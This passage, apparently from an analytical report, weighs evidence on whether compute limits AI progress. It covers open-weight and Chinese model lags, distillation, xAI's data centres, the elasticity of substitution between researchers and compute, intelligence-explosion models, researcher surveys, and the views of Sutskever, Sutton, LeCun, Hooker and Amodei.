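The people running these laboratories nevertheless describe chips as a serious constraint. In July 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. He also thought Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, because their methods and data were less efficient. The shortage of chips had not yet made them more efficient than their foreign rivals. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's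 Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to new research while his team used most of its compute to serve customers. At about the same time Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

Liang made his statement before his company succeeded, when he was not explaining a failure, and Lin describes a problem that any laboratory with many users and few chips would have. These are reasons to take both statements seriously, even though executives who are short of chips have an obvious motive to blame the shortage.

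### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Chinese companies make most of the best ones, so the lag of open-weight models is also a rough measure of how far China is behind. Epoch AI measured an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

The British and US governments have both tested GLM-5.2. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, covers only hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. CAISI (2026), an assessment by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, covers several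 fields and rates GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two more recent results.

| Measurement | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many fields | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many fields | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Many fields | About 6 months |
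| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The lag grew slightly on Epoch AI's general index but shrank in AISI's tests, so there is no clear trend. These estimates of the lag may also be too low. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that the public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two.

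A lag in months also doesn't measure how far ahead the newest closed models are, because researchers calculate it by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another general index. On the day of that calculation, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. AISI similarly warns that its result does not predict when open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

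Still, the best Chinese models have become useful as well as good at tests. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) says that a Moonshot model released in July 2026 rivals the leading American models on key benchmarks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

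### Copying and distillation

These lags are short given how unequal the budgets are. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. John Crox's comparison for Cotra's forecast put the growth in effective compute at 10.7-fold per year. At that rate, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods should be almost a year behind. A lag of four months corresponds to only 2.2 times less effective compute, and seven months to about 4 times less. By this rough calculation, the smaller laboratories would be getting 2.5 to 4.5 times as much out of each FLOP as the leaders.

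Laboratories with little compute could compensate by inventing better methods. DeepSeek invented several, including a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it generates text. But Epoch AI sees no reason to expect such laboratories to be more inventive in general. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which can test more ideas and pay higher salaries.

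Copying other laboratories' ideas takes fewer resources than inventing new ones. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a small academic team built a similar program within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details. The copy used about half the compute and scored 80 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for the original. However, large laboratories can copy from small ones just as easily, particularly when the small ones publish their models. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so access to published ideas has not removed their need to spend on research.

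Distillation favours laboratories that are behind, because it requires a stronger model to learn from. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. It alleged that MiniMax used at least ten million exchanges, which Epoch AI converts to perhaps 100 billion tokens. Distillation can work with much less data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of R1's output to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series. The version with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, close to R1's score, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion, solved 28.9%.

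Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, but probably not tenfold. That is close to the factor of 2.5 to 4.5 calculated above, though neither figure is precise. Distillation also can't be the whole explanation, because models generally learn to reason well through their own trial and error. The investor Sequoia Capital considers distillation an important Chinese advantage, but also credits the laboratories' researchers, engineering and own substantial compute.

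To the extent that distillation explains the short lag, the progress of Chinese laboratories is weaker evidence against the thesis than it seems. A model trained on Claude's outputs depends partly on Anthropic's computers. If American companies kept their best models private, the lag should grow, and the size of the increase would show how much the Chinese laboratories had relied on those models.

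### xAI and its tenants

xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, later built Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre. The company's Grok models do not lead the main capability indexes. But Colossus 2 is not used only for xAI's models, so Grok's ranking is not clear evidence against the thesis.

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's first data centre in Memphis, from SpaceX, which had taken over xAI in February. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Colossus 1 has over 220,000 chips and that xAI would continue to use Colossus 2. Musk said that xAI was training the next Grok on Colossus 2, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. But in June Scott (2026), in *SpaceX Becomes A "Neo Cloud" Landlord*, reported that Colossus 2 was supplying Anthropic as well. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX, and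 by November SpaceX was earning more than half its money by renting AI compute to these two companies, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. How much of Colossus 2 remains for Grok is unclear. Comparing Grok's rank with the size of both data centres in 2026 therefore credits xAI with compute that its competitors are using.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Google controls the most AI computing power, although another company owns the largest data centre. Google's best model in Epoch AI's table, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored slightly below GPT-5.5, but Google divides its chips among many products and customers.

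Grok 4 is a fairer test, because xAI trained it before renting out its data centres. At its release in July 2025 it scored about the same as OpenAI's o3, so xAI had reached the frontier in barely two years by buying hardware and using mostly known methods. A month later GPT-5 scored higher with about an eighth of the compute. Epoch AI suspects both Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size.

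Part of xAI's difficulty may come from how it assembled its machines. Colossus 1 contains several generations of chips, which made it poorly suited to training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*. During training, thousands of chips must exchange their results after every step, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones. Anthropic planned to use the site to answer users' questions, which is easier to divide because each question can go to a different group of chips. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX also had trouble with delays when it connected Colossus 1 to its other data centres. In 2017 Sutskever had told Musk that a cluster is valuable to research when it can work on a single large experiment, a standard Colossus 1 did not meet.

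Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but in the first quarter of 2026 its revenue and usage grew at a rate of 80-fold per year, and it had to restrict how much customers could use Claude. It agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent Colossus 1, according to Constantin. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 cost $12.9 billion to build, so ten or eleven months of rent would cover the construction. A shortage of inference compute clearly limited Anthropic's sales, but the company had built some of the world's best models before it rented Colossus 1. SpaceX had other motives for the deal, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, suspects that the deal reflects a mixture of financial engineering, a real shortage and a talent for building data centres quickly.

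### No small computers at the frontier

GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 with less compute, and Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with far less. These cases refute the idea that the laboratory with the largest training run will have the best model. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that compute is the main driver of progress over longer periods. A better method can outweigh a tenfold difference in compute over a year or two, but the leading laboratories have kept adding compute as well as improving their methods.

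xAI's experience weakens the sufficiency claim in the form that Sutskever gave it, in which researchers with enough hardware find the right algorithms. xAI had the hardware, but the reasoning methods it used came from elsewhere. It might have found its own with more time, so two years at one company cannot settle the question. The research-bottleneck claim comes out somewhat stronger. OpenAI put most of its compute into experiments, and Chinese laboratories with capable researchers and enough money still complained about chips. R1 limits how far the claim can go, because DeepSeek matched an important advance within months on a much smaller budget.

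None of these cases tests the necessity claim, because even the laboratories with "little" compute have enormous computers by earlier standards. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 had a combined peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than 300 times that of all the GPUs OpenAI owned in July 2017 and 2,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. So far no group has provided a real counterexample by reaching the frontier with a few dozen chips and without a stronger model to learn from.

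## Compute and researchers as inputs to AI research

In June 2017 Sutskever credited 95% of AI progress to running big experiments quickly. If he was right, a laboratory that hires more researchers without buying more chips should gain very little. The research-bottleneck claim therefore depends on how well researchers can make up for missing compute. They can to some extent, by thinking longer about which experiment to run or by testing an idea on a small model first. Compute can also save researchers' time, for example when a laboratory tries a hundred settings instead of working out which one is best.

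### Elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Here it is the percentage by which a cost-conscious laboratory increases its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million a year on researchers and $10 million on compute, and the price of compute halves:

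- If σ is 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions. The laboratory keeps the same compute per researcher, and compute's share of the budget falls from a half to a third.
- If σ is 1, it doubles its compute per researcher, and the share stays at a half.
- If σ is 2, it quadruples its compute per researcher, and the share rises to two thirds.

Economists call inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. A standard formula shows what this means for research:

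F = (½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is compute and L is researchers' work, all relative to today's level. The equal weights are only an example. If compute stays the same and the number of researchers grows, research effort rises to these multiples of today's:

| σ | Twice the researchers | Ten times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 |
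| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, fixed compute limits the speed of research no matter how many researchers are added. That limit can still be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the formula with a σ of 0.83, which implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold.

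### One dataset, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, were the first to try to estimate σ for frontier laboratories. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and checked how research compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

In the first model, the inputs are researchers and raw compute, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 2.58. When wages doubled relative to the price of compute, laboratories used about six times as much research compute per employee. If this estimate is right, researchers and compute can easily replace each other.

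The second model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the size of its frontier model:

experiments = x × research compute / training compute

The factor x accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. If they can judge a method reliably at a thousandth of full size, x is 1,000. This model gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that research needs people and large experiments in fixed proportions.

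The two models give different answers because the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. If a FLOP becomes half as expensive but the frontier model takes ten times as many, an experiment of that size costs five times as much. In the data, laboratories spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. In the first model, which uses the price per FLOP, this means they were replacing researchers with compute as it got cheaper, so the two inputs are substitutes. The second model uses the price of a frontier-sized experiment. Laboratories spent a larger share on compute even as that price rose, apparently because they couldn't do without it, so compute and researchers are complements in that model.

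One reason to prefer the second model, in which useful experiments grow along with the frontier model, is that it would explain two observations. The largest AI clusters are now tens of millions of times faster than the two gaming cards that trained AlexNet, while teams have grown from three people to thousands. If raw compute and researchers were strong complements, most of that extra hardware would have been useless. If they were easy substitutes, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ, as Whitfill and Wu point out, but it fell from 2.58 to −0.10.

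But the second estimate rests on a very weak assumption. Laboratories don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every laboratory in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by construction, apart from x, so nobody can learn from the data how laboratories trade researchers against experiments. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the second model accounts for 98% of the variation. The estimate of σ then depends only on how headcount moved with relative prices after controlling for training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

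The ratio of one to three is doubtful too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to something other than final training runs, which would make the ratio nine to one. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, note that spending outside final training runs also covers generating synthetic data and training models that companies never release. A wrong ratio does no harm if it stays the same from year to year, but a changing ratio could distort both estimates.

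The first result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which makes the inputs complements. In the formula with equal weights, a σ of 0.89 puts the ceiling on research effort at more than 300 times today's level, so the ceiling would hardly matter for years.

Both models also assume that laboratories know the cheapest way to do research. The spending of OpenAI, one of the four laboratories, partly reflects what Sutskever and his colleagues believed about compute. If they overestimated the value of large experiments, the data would reflect that mistake.

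### How much compute past inventions took

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, avoided the problem of secret budgets by studying published inventions. He listed 36 pre-training improvements that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. For each one, he used the original paper to add up the FLOP of every model trained for it and noted the speed of the hardware.

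The Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, including tests of its separate parts, on one machine with eight chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. By OpenAI's count, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used several thousand times as much compute in the same year. Nine of the 36 inventions took almost no FLOP, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently and nobody had to train a full model to check the result. Some of these still required many chips. ZeRO, which divides a model's training among many processors, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

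Barnett then found that about half of the inventions would still have been possible if every project had been limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

This is strong evidence that good ideas can come from small machines. Barnett couldn't count failed experiments, but including them wouldn't weaken the evidence much for the inventions that needed less compute. At a third of their top speed, eight H100s could repeat all the Transformer experiments about 2,000 times a year. Even if every success came with a hundred failures of the same size, they could run the experiments for about 20 such inventions a year.

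It is weaker evidence about the pace of research today. Barnett counts each invention once, however much it helped, and includes only the paper that introduced it, though later tests on larger models often took far more compute. The Transformer's inventors could show on eight chips that it worked, but they could not show how much its advantage would grow with scale. Barnett also leaves out closed laboratories, which run the largest experiments.

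The compute used to develop new inventions has also been growing 2.5-fold per year, excluding those that took almost none. On that trend, the median invention of 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP, more than it took to train Chinchilla. But researchers who have more chips tend to use them, so some of this growth may not have been necessary. If their compute were capped, they would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

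### Automated researchers on a fixed number of chips

How easily researchers can substitute for compute matters more now that AI systems do part of the research. If they could do all of it, each improvement would provide more or better AI researchers, who would find the next improvement sooner. Forecasters call such a dramatic acceleration an intelligence explosion. It could happen within months only if it did not have to wait for new data centres, so forecasters ask what would happen with existing chips.

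Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large the automated workforce could be. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and an AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day:

10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

The estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, but even the low end is at least two million, compared with the few thousand people a frontier company employs. It assumes that expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's systems.

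In Whitfill and Wu's model, the effect of such a workforce depends on σ. If σ is above 1, progress can keep accelerating as long as the workforce grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute limits research effort, and progress could accelerate indefinitely only if each discovery made the next one easier. In that case, a constant number of human researchers would also be enough to set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

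More efficient algorithms don't remove the limit in their second model. They get more out of the compute used for each experiment, but also out of the compute used for the frontier AI model, so the number of experiments near the frontier stays the same.

Compute can prevent an explosion even at a σ of exactly 1, where the formula has no ceiling. Chan and colleagues use the returns to research effort, which is how many times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if the returns are above 1. They take central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) and calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half if nothing else got in the way. But if compute has a weight of two thirds in research and researchers one third, doubling only the researchers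 counts as a third of a doubling, and the returns fall to between 0.4 and 0.6. Chan and colleagues leave this correction out of their calculation, though they describe the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. They also warn that rapid hardware growth may have inflated the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9.

Cunningham and colleagues look for signs that a self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. They roughly calculate that such an acceleration would require research productivity to rise by 15% for each point that models gain on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. Claude's score rose by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, so a fourfold gain works out to 9% per point.

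That comparison overstates the gain, because faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments. With a weight of one third for researchers and a σ of 1, making them four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising as models improve, but if experiments and researchers are complements, a shortage of experiments will lower it again.

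AI systems that do research also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running AI systems for internal programming had grown 100-fold in six months. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models only this use of compute. When AI systems learn to do more kinds of research task, each task gets a smaller share of the same chips. Progress can therefore sustain itself only if AI systems also become efficient enough in their use of compute. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research makes them about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 that self-sustaining progress requires in the model.

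An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. He warns against treating this figure as a probability, because the inputs are so uncertain. His model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, and adding a limit on experiments could lower the 49% but not raise it. Models of this kind therefore show, at most, that the compute needed to run AI researchers need not prevent an explosion. They can't show that an explosion is possible without more hardware.

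A small test described by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that spending more on AI agents to do research soon brings little further progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had an AI agent look for ways to train a small language model faster. The agent found cheap improvements at first, but its progress roughly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agent's result comes from a single run on one problem.

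### Can small experiments replace large ones?

According to a guest post published by Epoch AI, a central disagreement in this debate is whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. If they do, millions of AI researchers could work using existing chips.

Those who think small experiments are enough can point to scaling laws, which researchers already use to extrapolate from small runs. Chan and colleagues add that research may produce better ways of extrapolating, and that researchers could move towards methods that need less compute to test. Laboratories also don't have to test every idea at full size. Testing a thousand ideas, each with a thousandth of the compute used to train a frontier model, uses as much compute as one full-sized run. Testing the best three again at full size brings the total to the equivalent of four full-sized runs, compared with a thousand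 if every idea were tested at full size.

This plan fails for ideas that look useless at a thousandth of the size. Some algorithms help large models far more than small ones, and a laboratory that drops such an idea after a small test will probably never learn what it missed. The opposite mistake, keeping an idea that works only in small models, is less serious because the final test reveals it.

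AI researchers would also have to extrapolate better than people do, and keep improving. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a fixed x does not affect whether an explosion can happen, because a laboratory that always learns from runs a thousandth of the size can still run only a fixed number of experiments. If AI systems learned to judge methods at a ten-thousandth of the size, x would rise from 1,000 to 10,000, which would have the same effect as ten times as many research chips. Nobody has shown how far this could go. Experiments can't shrink forever, because very small models cannot do the tasks on which researchers want to compare methods.

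### Testing the 95% claim

None of this supports a figure as high as 95%. If researchers and experiments are complements, neither has a definite share of the result. A laboratory's spending can roughly stand in for those shares, since a well-run laboratory spends on each input in proportion to how much research responds to a small increase in it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went to researchers' pay, which leaves at most two thirds for compute. The Transformer also fits Sutskever's claim poorly, because its inventors published it in the same month he made the claim, after experiments on one machine.

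A weaker version of his claim holds up better. Laboratories need large experiments to find out which ideas work in large models, and they act as if this is true. Nobody yet knows how many of these experiments they need or whether they could manage with fewer.

The most useful data would be a laboratory's year-by-year record of the experiments behind its decisions to adopt or reject a method. Whitfill and Wu's first model would be closer to the truth if the typical size of these experiments in FLOP stayed the same while the frontier model grew, and their second would be closer if the experiments grew in proportion to it. Companies have these records, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standardised reports on how much compute limits progress.

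An experiment could measure σ directly. Ho and Whitfill propose randomising compute budgets, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory randomly vary both the staff and the compute its teams receive. The teams would have to receive very different amounts. With equal weights in the formula, doubling a team's researchers raises its output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 47% if σ is 2.58, and ordinary luck in research could easily obscure that gap. With ten times the researchers, output would be 1.8 times as high in the first case and 4.6 times as high in the second. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both, but managers would have to estimate very precisely for their answers to distinguish between the two values of σ.

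Few laboratories would give one team ten times the staff of another just to measure the effect. A laboratory could instead use AI agents, as Cunningham and colleagues also propose, and give identical copies different numbers of chips for their experiments. It would then have to test the agents' discoveries in a frontier-sized model, because if it tested them only in small models, it would be assuming that the results hold in large ones, which is the point in dispute.

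## Surveys and stated views of AI researchers

Asking researchers what holds them back costs much less than giving teams different numbers of chips, but their answers depend on how the question is worded, where they work and when they are asked. Critics of the compute-bottleneck thesis often cite two surveys, one about whether current methods are enough for AGI and one about what limits researchers' own projects.

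### Will scaling current approaches produce AGI?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of its community in March 2025. The survey received 475 responses, 67% from people who worked mainly in academia and 19% from people who worked mainly in corporate research (AAAI, 2025). The best-known result, as reported in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, is that 76% thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

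That is a large majority against the sufficiency claim, but the question did not measure support for the necessity claim. Someone who thinks AGI requires both an undiscovered learning method and an enormous data centre would also answer "very unlikely".

TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* describes the question as one about adding computing power and data to current AI models. AAAI's wording covers all current approaches, so a doubtful answer is a stronger position. But the wording does not define when an improved method stops being "current". Reasoning models were new at the time, and some respondents may have counted them as current while others did not.

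The respondents were not a random sample of the people who build frontier models. They also chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% the questions on robots and other AI with a body, so the 76% may not refer to all 475. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit facts and rules. Frontier laboratories rely mainly on neural networks, so people who doubt that approach may be overrepresented in the survey.

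Another survey shows how much wording and timing can affect forecasts. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers when machines would outperform people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The date for a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation was 2116, although the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. A year earlier, the date for the first description had been 2060.

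### Do researchers lack chips or colleagues?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, surveyed American AI researchers about their own work. In its 2023 report on more than 400 respondents, more of them named talent than compute as an important factor in a project's success. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues analysed answers from over 500 participants in the same survey. They found that participants were more concerned about talent and data than about compute, with few differences between academia and industry.

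This is evidence against the research-bottleneck claim for the typical researcher. However, people choose projects that suit their equipment. A professor with eight GPUs doesn't plan to train a rival to GPT-4, and so may never experience compute as the obstacle. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race*, CSET's report found that the researchers most eager for more compute already used more than their peers. The survey's lead author, Musser (2023), wanted policy to suit the whole field and not just "a few important but anomalous language models", which are the models the compute-bottleneck thesis is mostly about.

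The answers are also old. The survey ran in June and July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release (CSET, *Compute Survey 2022*). In 2023, CSET's *How Important is Compute to the Future of AI* added that growth in the computing needs of the largest models was slowing. But Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew about 24-fold between GPT-4 and Grok 4, or almost fourfold per year, close to the average rate for 2012 to 2022.

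### Sutskever's return to research

Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment, in which adding data and compute to a known recipe reliably gave a better model. But the supply of data is finite, and he did not believe that 100 times the scale would transform everything. He therefore saw the field returning to research, "just with big computers".

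The Chinchilla formula implies that 100 times the compute would roughly halve a model's reducible loss. Sutskever can accept this and still doubt that more compute would fix the problem he sees, which is that models generalise much worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. In his view, the second will probably have the better career, and today's models resemble the first. This could explain why a model that passes hard tests can fix a bug, introduce a second one and then bring back the original.

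Sutskever thinks people have a better way of learning than AI systems, and not just more inherited knowledge. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare animals for seeing and moving, but people also learn recent inventions such as mathematics and programming well. This makes it unlikely that people inherit knowledge of programming, but evolution may still have supplied the general ability to learn, which researchers would have to discover. Sutskever also allowed that human neurons may do more computation than we think, which would make the task harder, so he left the necessity claim open.

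In 2017 he expected that researchers with enough hardware would find the right algorithms. His list of missing ideas began with how to use an understanding of one thing to learn another. Eight years later, when thousands of times more hardware was available, he considered essentially the same problem unsolved. This counts against his old position but does not refute it, because he had never said exactly how much hardware would be enough.

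He changed his mind more clearly about the research bottleneck. He told Patel that in the 1990s researchers had good ideas but computers too small to demonstrate them, while now there are "more companies than ideas". He pointed out that AlexNet needed two GPUs and that no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64, which he compared to about two of today's. Together, 64 good chips from 2017 have less than a third of the peak speed of one B200.

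Patel objected that the Transformer became the standard design only after researchers had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever's laboratory, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), had raised $3 billion, while OpenAI was spending perhaps $5–6 billion a year on experiments. But Sutskever said that larger companies divide their compute among many projects and that SSI had enough to prove its ideas.

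Sutskever's view began to change while he was still OpenAI's chief scientist. In a 2023 interview with Patel, he said that hardware was "just not an issue", although he also attributed most progress to compute and data combined. Three days after the 2025 interview, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

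In July 2026 SSI agreed to a partnership that will increase its compute tenfold (NVIDIA, 2026). Sutskever said SSI had research "worthy of scaling up" (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026) and that it concerned overlooked aspects of how the human brain works (The Decoder, *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*). This fits his 2025 view that a small laboratory finds an idea first and then needs a large computer to develop it. But SSI had released no notable models or papers by July 2026, so outsiders could not judge the idea.

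### Sutton and LeCun: learning from the world

People who believe in scaling often cite Sutton's "bitter lesson", but Sutton himself considers language models a dead end. He told Patel in September 2025 that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He argued that it has no goal and gets no feedback on whether what it says is true, whereas an animal acts, sees the result and adjusts. Sutton expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake language models, because they won't be limited by the supply of human text.

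DeepMind's Go programs are evidence for Sutton's view. AlphaGo, which started from human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, then beat that version by 100 games to none. But Go, like Dota 2, is much easier to simulate and score than most work. Language models already get a kind of experience from reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, though they usually stop changing once training ends. Sutton objects to the method and the data used to train them, but he still expects the methods that make the best use of growing compute to win.

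Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants machines to learn from the world, mainly through video. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about 50 times the amount of text used to train a large language model, though much of the visual data is repetitive.

LeCun also argues that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has an independent probability e of taking the answer irreparably off course, the probability that an answer of n tokens is right is:

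(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.1%, the formula gives a 1,000-token answer a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer less than a 1 in 20,000 chance. Reasoning models now write 10,000-token solutions and often get them right. They can notice a mistake and go back, which the formula assumes is impossible.

LeCun's alternative is a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions so that a machine can plan. It predicts an abstract description of the next scene instead of every pixel, since nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move. In 2025 his team at Meta trained such a model, V-JEPA 2, on over a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories used it to pick up and place objects, with success rates of 65–80%. The result is promising, but the task was simple, and it doesn't show that the approach would reach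 human-level AI sooner. In January 2026, after leaving Meta to found a world-model company, LeCun told the Financial Times that language models were a dead end as a route to superintelligence.

### Hooker on weakening returns

Sara Hooker, who previously led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between compute and performance is becoming less reliable. Small new models often outperform much larger old ones. Developers can remove many of a network's parameters after training with little loss of performance, but a network trained without those parameters from the start performs worse. She takes this as a sign that current training is very inefficient. Large networks also use much of their capacity on rare examples. In her view, better data and more computation when a model answers now improve performance more efficiently than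 larger training runs.

One of Hooker's examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the older Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The gap in training compute is smaller. By the 6ND rule, Falcon, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly five times Llama's 7 × 10²³. The example still shows that methods improved, but counting parameters exaggerates the improvement. It also doesn't show that making Llama larger would have helped little, and Meta's larger Llama 3 models did perform better. Hooker's evidence is therefore stronger against the claim that compute is the main driver of progress than for the claim that added compute brings weaker returns within one generation of methods.

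### Amodei and Altman on continued scaling

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that he still held his "big blob of compute" hypothesis, which he had written down in 2017. He argued that clever new techniques matter little compared with a few basic ingredients: compute, the amount and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep improving the model, and numerical stability. He said reinforcement learning was now showing the same steady gains as pre-training had. Ord considers such gains too expensive to continue. Amodei was about 90% confident that "a country of geniuses in a data centre" would exist within ten years, and thought it might take only one to three.

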